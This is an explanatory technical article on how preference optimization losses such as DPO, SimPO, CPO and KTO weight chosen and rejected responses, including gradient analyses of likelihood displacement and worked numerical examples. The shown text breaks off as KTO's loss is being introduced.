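# How preference optimization losses weight good and bad examples

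## Background: training a language model on good and bad answers

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a large language model, in which the model learns from answers that people or another model have marked as better or worse. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and usually after the model has been trained to imitate good example answers. For several years the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fitted a separate reward model to human judgments, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well under it. In 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed a simpler method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains on the marked answers directly with a single loss function. Many variants followed. In *Lecture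 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models that used DPO or a mixture containing it, though in Lambert's view the method leads to a solid model but not the best one.

Every preference optimization loss raises the probability of good answers and lowers the probability of bad ones, but the losses differ in how strongly they do each.

### The probability of a whole answer

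A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a complete answer $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Products of this kind are minute, so researchers take logarithms and add. If each token of a hundred-token answer has probability 0.37, each contributes about −1, and the answer's log-probability is about −100. That is an ordinary value. Longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities simply because they have more terms to add. A fall of 1 in log-probability makes an answer $e$ (about 2.7) times less likely.

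### What imitation leaves unused

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on good answers only. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and each update makes the example answer more probable. Since probabilities sum to one, the total probability of all other answers must fall. But the loss doesn't single out bad answers, and an update that raises the probability of one answer tends to raise the probability of similar text.

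In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the better answers from a dialogue dataset. The log-probabilities of the better and worse answers rose together, even though the model never trained on the worse ones, and the worse answers sometimes became more probable than the better ones. The model had learned the general form of dialogue but not which answers to prefer. Similarly, in the DPO summarization experiments, further fine-tuning the SFT model on only the better summaries gave no significant gain.

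It is harder to tell how much information the bad answers hold. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tried to isolate it with grade-school science questions. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then scored each option by the first copy's log-likelihood minus the second's. Training on 6,615 correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, but barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong answers. Subtracting the second copy's log-likelihood brought accuracy to 81%, and going from 64 to 128 wrong answers alone added nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret attribute the gain to knowledge the pretrained model already had, since wrong answers to a few hundred questions could hardly have supplied it.

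Both copies of the model were trained by ordinary imitation, so neither was trained to make wrong answers less likely. The combined scorer can choose between options but cannot easily write text. Even answers taken from an unrelated benchmark brought accuracy to 70%, which suggests that part of the gain comes from cancelling out generic fluency rather than from anything specific to the mistakes. Still, plausible wrong answers helped most, and imitation had made little use of them.

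### Paired and unpaired data

Datasets of good and bad answers come in two layouts. Paired data gives two answers to the same prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Unpaired data gives one answer at a time, labeled as a desirable or undesirable example. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the company's training library TRL, illustrates both with the prompt "The sky is". The paired record has "blue" as the chosen response and "green" as the rejected one, and the unpaired record has "blue" with the label True.

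DPO needs pairs of responses, but KTO, the best-known loss for unpaired data, needs only a label marking each response as good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that these labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a KTO trainer that also accepts pairs and splits them automatically, marking the chosen response True and the rejected one False. This assumes the chosen response is good, but it may be a poor answer that was only better than the rejected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their own use of this conversion naive and adopt it for simplicity.

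On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data comes from another model, from people, or from an earlier version of the model.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO starts from the objective that RLHF already used: find the model with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model where training begins. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turned round, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the model:

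$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The leading term is the implicit reward. It is positive when training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model and negative when training has made it less likely. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. (Losses that score single examples get no such cancellation and need some other baseline.)

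DPO then borrows the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that one answer beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $m$ for the margin:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

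Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients, with respect to $\theta$, of the log-probabilities of $y_c$ and $y_r$. Each is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that response's log-probability fastest. The loss for one pair, and its gradient, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[g_c - g_r\big]$$

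Training steps against the gradient, and the gradient has a minus sign in front, so each update follows the term in brackets. This pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The part that pushes the rejected response down is called the negative gradient.

The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ measures how wrong the model still is about the pair. It equals 0.5 when the margin is zero, approaches 1 when the model ranks the bad answer far above the good one, and approaches 0 when the margin is large. Pairs that the model already orders well therefore contribute almost nothing to training. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving this factor out can cause the model to degenerate.

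The remaining factor, $\beta$, scales the step, but it has a larger effect inside $\sigma$. A large $\beta$ shrinks the updates at even a modest margin, which keeps the model near the reference, while a small $\beta$ lets training move it much further. The DPO experiments used values from 0.05 to 5.

The product $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ multiplies both halves of the bracket, so DPO's chosen weight and rejected weight are equal, and the weight ratio is 1 for every pair at every step. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites DPO as a sum of positive learning and negative learning with this shared weight. The chosen and rejected answers can still have unequal effects, because their gradients can differ in size and can overlap.

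### One pair with numbers

If $\beta = 0.1$ and both responses in a pair start at a log-probability of −100, with the model still identical to its reference, the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training, the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen to −110 and that of the rejected response to −140.

Relative to the reference, the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 10 and that of the rejected one by 40, so the margin has grown by 30. Then $\beta m = 3$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(3)$, about 0.049, which is close to its minimum of zero. The shared weight has shrunk from 0.05 to about 0.0047, so the pair has little further influence on training. Yet the chosen response is $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000, times less likely than it was at the start.

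Whether a 10-unit drop in an answer's log-probability is alarming depends on how it is distributed across the tokens. If it is spread evenly over a hundred tokens, each token's log-probability falls by 0.1, which makes the token about 10% less probable. If the entire drop is on the first token, the model will almost never begin that answer again.

The DPO loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen by 10 and the rejected one had fallen by 20. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the margin can grow: both responses rise but the chosen one rises faster, both fall but the chosen one falls more slowly, or the rejected response falls while the chosen one holds steady or rises. Most practitioners have the third in mind, but DPO often makes both responses fall.

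Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the problem likelihood displacement. It occurs when training reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The same definition applies to a single pair. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero, and cites eleven papers that report it. Displacement is largely caused by overlap between the two responses' gradients.

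### Three kinds of asymmetry

If pushing down the rejected response drags the chosen one with it, an obvious remedy is to push unequally. Chen and colleagues show that any loss built from the two log-probabilities yields an update of the same form,

$$w_c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - w_r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

so that the choice of loss comes down to the chosen weight $w_c$ and the rejected weight $w_r$. The literature describes many losses as "asymmetric" in this sense, but the word covers three different things.

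One kind of weight is a constant set by hand. KTO multiplies its loss on desirable examples by $\lambda_D$ and its loss on undesirable ones by $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default. Adding the SFT loss on the chosen response (an NLL term) to a preference loss also adds a fixed coefficient to the chosen response's weight.

Weights can also change with the model's current probabilities. NPO, a method for making a model unlearn unwanted text, puts less weight on that text as its probability falls relative to the reference model's. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) applies a similar weighting to the rejected answers in DPO. DPO's own weight also changes during training, but equally for preferred and rejected answers.

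The table gives the weights for the pair above, before and after training, under DPO, DPO plus an NLL term with an arbitrary coefficient of 0.1, and DIL-BCE. DIL-BCE is a loss derived from imitation learning in which each response's weight depends only on that response.

| Loss | Chosen / rejected weight at the start | Chosen / rejected weight after training | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.0047 / 0.0047 | 1 throughout |
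| DPO with NLL term | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.105 / 0.0047 | from 3 to about 22 |
| DIL-BCE | 0.5 / 0.5 | about 1 / 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | from 1 to about 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Only the ratios are comparable across rows, because the learning rate can offset a difference in overall scale. In the NLL row, the coefficient is constant but the ratio changes during training, which is one reason the two kinds are easy to confuse. DIL-BCE has almost stopped pushing the rejected response down and is pushing the chosen one back up at nearly full strength.

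The third source of asymmetry is the dataset. Unpaired data, unlike paired data, can contain different numbers of good and bad answers. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one and equal constants, the negative gradient has ten times as many terms. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the constants so that $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ falls between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ count the desirable and undesirable examples. In this case, if $\lambda_U = 1$, then $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 13, for example, offsets the shortage of good answers and brings the weighted totals close to even, at a ratio of 1.3.

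### What experiments have to settle

The loss formula determines how much weight each example gets, but finding out how those weights affect the model takes experiments. One open question is how many good examples can be replaced by bad ones, or the reverse, before the model gets worse, which matters to anyone paying for labels. Another is whether a different weighting prevents displacement, in which the chosen responses become less likely during training. This is easy to measure because it only requires the log-probabilities of those responses before and after training.

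Output quality matters most and is the hardest to measure. It is the quality of the answers the model writes after training, as judged by people, other models or tests with known solutions. Displacement is a poor proxy for it because chosen responses are often off-policy text that the model would never have written, and a model can assign them less probability while its own answers improve. Chen and colleagues, whose method aims to protect the chosen response, concede that doing so is not always optimal. Lambert argues that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. If Lambert is right, the gains from reweighting should be small, and experiments will need close controls to detect them.

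## When the chosen response loses probability: the gradient analysis

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so both can fall by the same amount without changing the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* adds that the loss does not determine which other responses gain the probability these two lose. If DPO had a reward for every possible response, those rewards and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine every response's probability, but a dataset with two responses per prompt determines only one difference in log-probability per prompt.

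*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how large the drop can be. Two responses both correctly calculate that a printer needs 12 minutes to print 200 pages, and their rewards are almost the same, 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO training lowered the log-probability of the chosen response from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2. The gap between them grew from 29 to 322, but a correct answer that had been a plausible output for the model became almost impossible.

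*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the same drift over a longer run, with GPT-2 Medium and 100 pairs of dialogue responses. Between the first epoch and the thousandth, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and that of the rejected ones from −258.9 to −436.9. (An epoch is one pass over the data. DPO runs normally make one or a few, so this is an extreme case.)

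The loss permits these falls but does not require them. Whether they happen depends on the gradients.

### Two weights and two directions

Write $z_c$ and $z_r$ for the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and take any loss $\mathcal{L}(z_c, z_r)$ that depends on the model only through these two numbers. The reference model's log-probabilities may appear too, but they are constants. The chain rule then gives the direction of the update:

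$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = w_c\, g_c - w_r\, g_r, \qquad w_c = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c}, \quad w_r = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_r}$$

Chen and colleagues arrive at the two-weight update this way. Some token-level variants of DPO also change the directions $g_c$ and $g_r$, for instance by counting important tokens more heavily, but they keep the two weights equal.

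The loss for CPO (contrastive preference optimization) is $-\log\sigma(\beta u) - \lambda z_c$, where $u = z_c - z_r$ is a margin without a reference model and the second term is an NLL term. The derivative of the first term is $-\beta\sigma(-\beta u)$ with respect to $z_c$ and $\beta\sigma(-\beta u)$ with respect to $z_r$. The NLL term adds $\lambda$ to the chosen weight only. The weights for the other losses in the table are derived the same way. IPO is identity preference optimization, SimPO is simple preference optimization and SLiC is sequence likelihood calibration. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ mean something different in each loss, $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the lengths of the responses in tokens, and $\bar u = \beta z_c/\ell_c - \beta z_r/\ell_r$ is SimPO's length-normalized margin.

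| Loss | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ | 1 |
| IPO | $2(\lambda - m)$ | $2(\lambda - m)$ | 1 |
| SimPO | $(\beta/\ell_c)\,\sigma(\gamma - \bar u)$ | $(\beta/\ell_r)\,\sigma(\gamma - \bar u)$ | $\ell_r/\ell_c$ |
| CPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u) + \lambda$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)$ | $1 + \lambda/[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)]$ |
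| SLiC | $1 + \lambda$ while $u < \gamma$, then $\lambda$ | 1 while $u < \gamma$, then 0 | $1 + \lambda$, then unbounded |

DPO and IPO each weight the chosen and rejected responses equally because both losses depend only on the margin. As the margin grows, DPO's weights shrink toward zero but stay positive, while IPO's reach zero at a target margin $\lambda$ and turn negative beyond it, so training then reduces the margin.

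In SimPO, the inequality comes from response length. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the ratio is 0.5, so the push down on the rejected response is twice as strong as the push up on the chosen one. IPO can behave the same way in practice because the implementation in Hugging Face's TRL library averages log-probabilities over tokens.

In CPO and SLiC, the NLL term makes the weights on the chosen and rejected responses unequal. In CPO, the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight rises steadily as the model learns the pair, as it does for DPO with an NLL term. In SLiC, the change is abrupt. Once the margin passes $\gamma$, the rejected response stops contributing to the gradient, and training becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. KTO belongs to a different family of losses, in which each weight depends on only one response.

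### How the two log-probabilities move

A training step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta(w_c g_c - w_r g_r)$. For a small step, the change in a response's log-probability is the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

$$\Delta z_c \approx \eta\left(w_c \lVert g_c\rVert^2 - w_r \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta z_r \approx \eta\left(w_c \langle g_c, g_r\rangle - w_r \lVert g_r\rVert^2\right)$$

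The first term in the upper line comes from the chosen response's half of the update and raises that response's probability. The second term comes from the rejected response's half, and it lowers the chosen response's probability when the two gradients point in similar directions. Their inner product is then positive, so a step that makes the rejected response less likely also makes the chosen one less likely, and a step that makes the chosen response more likely does the same for the rejected one.

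Three ratios decide the outcome. Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Let $k = \lVert g_r\rVert / \lVert g_c\rVert$ be the length of the rejected gradient relative to the chosen one, and let $R = w_c/w_r$ be the weight ratio. If both weights and $\rho$ are positive, dividing through shows that the chosen response does not fall when $R \ge \rho k$, and that the rejected response does not rise when $R \le k/\rho$. Both hold inside the interval

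$$\rho k \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{k}{\rho}$$

which Chen and colleagues call the disentanglement band. Below it both log-probabilities fall, and above it both rise. If $\rho$ is zero or negative, every positive ratio is safe.

If the cosine similarity is 0.8 and the rejected gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, the interval runs from $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ to $1.5/0.8 = 1.875$. The next table gives the changes for several weight ratios, with the rejected weight, the step size and the length of the chosen gradient set to 1.

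| Weight ratio | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.81 | +0.81 |
| 1.5 | +0.30 | −0.45 | +0.75 |
| 1.875 | +0.675 | 0 | +0.675 |
| 3 | +1.80 | +1.35 | +0.45 |
| 6 | +4.80 | +4.95 | −0.15 |

DPO's ratio of 1 lies below the interval, so both responses lose probability. DPO also gives the largest gain in margin of the six. These results are connected because, at a fixed rejected weight, extra weight on the chosen response slows the growth of the margin exactly when $\rho k$ is above 1, which is also the condition for DPO to lower the chosen response's probability.

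The last row shows the opposite failure. When the ratio exceeds 5.25, training on the chosen response raises the rejected response's log-probability faster than the chosen response's own, so the margin shrinks. An NLL term can produce ratios this large late in training, though the shrinking margin then restores some of the weight on the rejected response.

For DPO the condition simplifies to $\rho \le \min(k, 1/k)$. Two gradients of equal length always satisfy it, however similar their directions. If the rejected gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, any cosine similarity above 0.67 lowers the chosen response's probability.

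### When the two responses are nearly alike

As the similarity approaches 1, the two ends of the interval close in on $k$. On a logarithmic scale its width is $2\lvert\log\rho\rvert$, which goes to zero. Keeping $k$ at 1.5:

| Cosine similarity | Safe weight ratios | Chosen / rejected change at ratio 1.5 | Chosen / rejected change at DPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 3 | +0.75 / −1.125 | +0.25 / −1.50 |
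| 0.8 | 1.2 to 1.875 | +0.30 / −0.45 | −0.20 / −1.05 |
| 0.95 | 1.425 to 1.579 | +0.075 / −0.113 | −0.425 / −0.825 |
| 0.99 | 1.485 to 1.515 | +0.015 / −0.023 | −0.485 / −0.765 |

When the two responses have very similar gradients, a safe ratio of weights is hard to hit and separates the responses only slowly. At a similarity of 0.99, the best ratio separates them fifty times more slowly than at 0.5. DPO still widens the margin fairly quickly at 0.99, but it does so by lowering the probability of both responses, with the rejected one falling faster. No choice of weights avoids this tradeoff, because the two gradients are nearly the same. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) concludes from the link between displacement and similar pairs that these pairs may still carry useful information, even if a fixed margin loss is the wrong way to extract it.

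The midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale is $R = k$, where each weight is inversely proportional to the length of its gradient. Chen and colleagues recommend this value because it leaves the most room for fluctuations in either direction, and they based a method called reward calibration on it.

It also makes SimPO's odd-looking length weights look more reasonable. If gradients grew in proportion to response length, SimPO's ratio $\ell_r/\ell_c$ would be exactly at the midpoint.

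### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues had published much of this eighteen months earlier, in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (October 2024). They derived the same two equations for a single training step, with the same pair of weights, and used the name "gradient entanglement" for the way the change in each log-probability depends on the gradient of the other. They also proposed setting the weight ratio to $k$, and their analysis covered KTO and another loss that scores the two responses separately. Chen and colleagues added the explicit interval, the argument for its midpoint, and the weights for DIL-BCE and related losses.

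The equations don't explain why the two gradients are so similar. Yuan and colleagues attribute the similarity to the tokens that the responses share.

The easiest case is a sentiment task where the chosen response is the single word "Positive" and the rejected one is "Negative", so the two words compete for probability at the same position. In a simplified model where only the last layer is trained and probability starts out evenly spread over $M$ candidate tokens, the inner product of the gradients of the two words' log-probabilities is $-\lVert h\rVert^2/M$, where $h$ is the model's internal state at that position. Because this is negative, DPO raises the probability of "Positive" and lowers that of "Negative", as intended.

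If the two responses continue identically after the word that differs, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same phrase with "Negative", the loss raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". These contexts are so similar that the model handles them with largely the same parameters, so the two updates push against each other. Yuan and colleagues assume, following earlier work, that the model is more confident about the shared tokens after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Under that assumption, the downward push outweighs the upward one, because the gradient of a token's log-probability is smaller when the model is more confident in that token.

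Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the model gives the shared token a probability of 0.9 in the chosen context and 0.7 in the rejected one. The gradients with respect to the two token scores are $(0.1, -0.1)$ and $(0.3, -0.3)$. They point in the same direction, but the rejected gradient is three times as long. If both contexts use the same scores, a DPO step changes those scores by $(-0.2, 0.2)$, which lowers the shared token's log-probability by 0.04 in the chosen context and by 0.12 in the rejected one. Each additional shared token adds a similar loss, but the single token that differs contributes only one gain.

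Yuan and colleagues confirmed the pattern with GPT-2 small. The chosen response gained probability only in the single-word version of the task. It lost some probability when the two responses shared a short ending, and more when they shared a long one. When they compared gradients token by token, those for "positive" and "negative" had a similarity below zero, while those for identical tokens had a much higher similarity, in some cases close to 1.

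They trained Mistral 7B with nine losses on a realistic task, summarizing Reddit posts. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, while the four losses that add some form of likelihood term for the chosen response, including CPO and SLiC, raised the chosen response's log-probability. Chen and colleagues later measured the ratios directly in Pythia-410M, a small open model. Under DPO and IPO, the ratios repeatedly dipped below the interval while the probabilities of both responses fell. Under CPO, the ratios moved toward or past the upper end while both probabilities rose.

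### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, attribute DPO's weaknesses to three tendencies: a *drastic drop* in the likelihood of rejected responses, *degradation* into merely suppressing them, and *dispersion* of probability onto responses outside the dataset. The analysis starts from derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves, where the entanglement analysis uses log-probabilities. Writing $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ for the two probabilities,

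$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial \pi_r}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial \pi_c} = -\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}$$

When the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected response has probability 0.02, the derivative for the rejected response is five times as large as the one for the chosen response. If $\beta$ is below 1, the derivative for the rejected response grows without bound as $\pi_r$ goes to zero, while the derivative for the chosen response vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually loses its ability to steer the chosen response.

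This result is consistent with the equal weights in the first table. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), whose method in *AdaDPO* starts from the same imbalance, acknowledge that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities and that the asymmetry arises only in probabilities. The derivative with respect to $\pi$ is the derivative with respect to $\log \pi$ divided by $\pi$. Backpropagation multiplies this by the gradient of $\pi$ with respect to the parameters, which is $\pi$ times the gradient of $\log \pi$, so the factors of $\pi$ cancel. The exploding derivative therefore doesn't affect the parameter update. Both responses have the same weight in that update, $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, so their contributions fade together.

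The same objection applies when Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients they find balanced. They differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to rewards, and differentiating DPO's loss with respect to its implicit rewards gives the same result. The more basic difference is that a reward model doesn't generate text and its scores don't have to sum to a fixed total.

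One real asymmetry behind the first property is that a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. In the printer example, the chosen response's log-probability could rise by at most 14.3, while the rejected response's could fall by hundreds.

The pairwise equations miss dispersion because they follow only two responses. Yan and colleagues illustrate it with a small neural network that chooses among ten responses to four prompts. Chosen and rejected responses start at a probability of 0.12 each, and two responses never appear in the data. The chosen responses gain probability at first, then lose it as the unseen ones gain. This decline must come from the network's shared layers, through updates for either the same prompt or the others, because a DPO step would always raise the chosen response's probability if each prompt had its own set of adjustable scores. Shared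 tokens cannot be the cause, because each response is a single indivisible choice.

Their experiments with Baichuan2, a Chinese-English model, compare sources of data. When the model itself had written both responses in each pair (on-policy data), the share of math answers with top marks from GPT-4 rose from 32.2% to 37.1% at 13 billion parameters and from 44.5% to 47.5% at 33 billion. When both responses came from elsewhere (off-policy data), the share fell to 26.8% in the smaller model but rose to 46.6% in the larger. Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy data to the rejected responses, which start out more probable and so take longer to collapse. This may be right, but changing the source also changes the content and quality of the answers, and the off-policy gain in the larger model fits the explanation poorly.

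### Does the mathematics require a fall?

*From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up to the DPO paper by Rafailov and others, argues that falling likelihoods are what one should expect. The argument rests on an identity. Sample answers from the reference model, and average the implicit reward over them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

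The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. The average is therefore zero before training and becomes negative as soon as the model differs from its reference at all.

The identity holds for the average over all the answers the reference model might give, and chosen responses are only a selection of these. Suppose only two answers are possible, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and training raises the chosen one to 0.9 and lowers the rejected one to 0.1. The log-ratios are $+0.59$ and $-1.61$. Their average is $-0.51$, which equals minus the KL divergence, even though the chosen answer has gained probability. If both responses in every pair are sampled from the reference model, the identity limits the average over chosen and rejected responses together, and a large enough fall in the rejected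 ones can satisfy it.

*From r to Q* concedes this and adds a further step. Practitioners often fine-tune on the chosen responses before running DPO. If the reference model then reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, averaging over its samples is the same as averaging over chosen responses, so the chosen responses must lose probability on average. This step is valid when the match is exact, but in practice fine-tuning only approximates the distribution, and the responses people track during DPO are usually ones the model has already trained on, not fresh samples. The identity also holds for any change to the model, good or bad, so it shows nothing specific to DPO.

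The experiments only partly fit the argument. When Pythia 2.8B was trained on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of chosen responses fell if the model had been fine-tuned first, and stayed above zero if it had not. But Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries without fine-tuning it first, and DPO still lowered the probability of the chosen responses. The identity does not constrain those probabilities, because the summaries were not sampled from Mistral. Overlapping gradients explain both results more easily, because fine-tuning on the chosen responses raises their probability, which makes their gradients smaller relative to those of the rejected responses.

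### Where the analysis can fail

The equations are first-order approximations that treat the log-probabilities as changing linearly over a step. In their GPT-2 experiments with shared endings, Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen response's probability fell even though the condition for it to rise was satisfied. They suspect that the approximation was too loose. Chen and colleagues report stretches of training on Mistral 7B in which the weight ratio stayed largely inside the interval while both responses lost probability. They use the equations to find which way a loss tends to push the probabilities, and don't claim to predict whole trajectories. The interval also moves, since $\rho$ and $k$ vary across steps and pairs.

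The derivation also assumes that the parameters move straight along the negative gradient, but language models are almost always trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and adds momentum from earlier steps. Rescaling can make two gradients more or less similar than they were in raw form. Chen and colleagues trained all their models with AdamW but measured similarity on the raw gradients, and mostly on those of the final layer alone.

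The most serious omission is probably everything else in the dataset. A response's log-probability moves with every update, including those for other prompts. For a batch of pairs indexed by $i$, the full first-order change in the chosen response of one pair is

$$\Delta z_c \approx \eta \sum_i \left( w_c^{(i)} \langle g_c, g_c^{(i)} \rangle - w_r^{(i)} \langle g_c, g_r^{(i)} \rangle \right)$$

up to the averaging over the batch. The interval describes one term of this sum. In the runs of Chen and colleagues, each batch held 32 pairs and training made a single pass over a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, so any given pair contributed directly to one update out of some two thousand. The rest of its movement came from other pairs.

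The printer example suggests how much other pairs can matter. The loss that Lan and colleagues propose multiplies the rejected response's part of the margin by the difference between the two rewards. That difference is 0.04 here, so the weight ratio is 25. Under the single-pair equations, if the similarity between the gradients is 0.8, the rejected response's log-probability should rise unless its gradient is more than 20 times as long as the chosen response's. Instead, the rejected response's log-probability fell from −43.4 to −321.1, while the chosen response's rose slightly, to −10.4. Two correct solutions to the same math problem are unlikely to have such different gradients, so other pairs with larger reward differences are the more plausible cause.

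## KTO and other losses that score each example separately

In DPO, the chosen and rejected responses in a pair share one weight, set by the margin. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) calculates a weight for each example from its own implicit reward and a baseline, so it can train on unpaired data. The gradients of good and bad responses still overlap as they do in DPO, so separate weights change the size of each response's update but don't stop the updates from interfering with each other.

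### What KTO takes from prospect theory

The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge risky outcomes. According to the theory, people compare an outcome $z$ with a reference point $z_0$, such as the money they already have, and experience the difference as a gain or a loss. In the 1992 version, the subjective value is

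$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{a} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -\lambda\,(z_0 - z)^{a} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to price monetary gambles, the median values were $a = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$.

An exponent below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity. Winning \$100 has a value of 57.5, and a second \$100 adds only 48.4. The coefficient $\lambda$ produces loss aversion, since losing \$100 has a value of −129.5. Someone with these median values would accept a coin flip that might cost \$100 only if the possible prize were at least \$251 or so. (This leaves out the theory's treatment of how people distort probabilities, which KTO also leaves out.)

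Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that DPO already has some of these features, with the rejected response's reward as the reference point. They designed KTO from the value function itself.

### Building the loss

The "outcome" in KTO is the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, written $r(x,y)$ here. A single labeled answer has no rejected partner to serve as a reference point. KTO instead uses the average implicit reward of the answers the model itself would give to the prompt, which is a KL divergence:

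$$z_0(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y')\big] = \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Subtracting this average also cancels the uncomputable term $\beta \log Z(x)$, as subtracting the rejected response's reward does in DPO. What remains is

$$u = \beta\,\big[r(x,y) - z_0(x)\big]$$

which is the answer's reward relative to what the model typically writes for that prompt.

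The power curve in the original value function is numerically unstable in training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function $\sigma$. It also flattens out for large gains and large losses, and $\beta$ controls how quickly. Two constants, $\lambda_D$ for desirable examples and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones, take the place of $\lambda$. The loss for one example is

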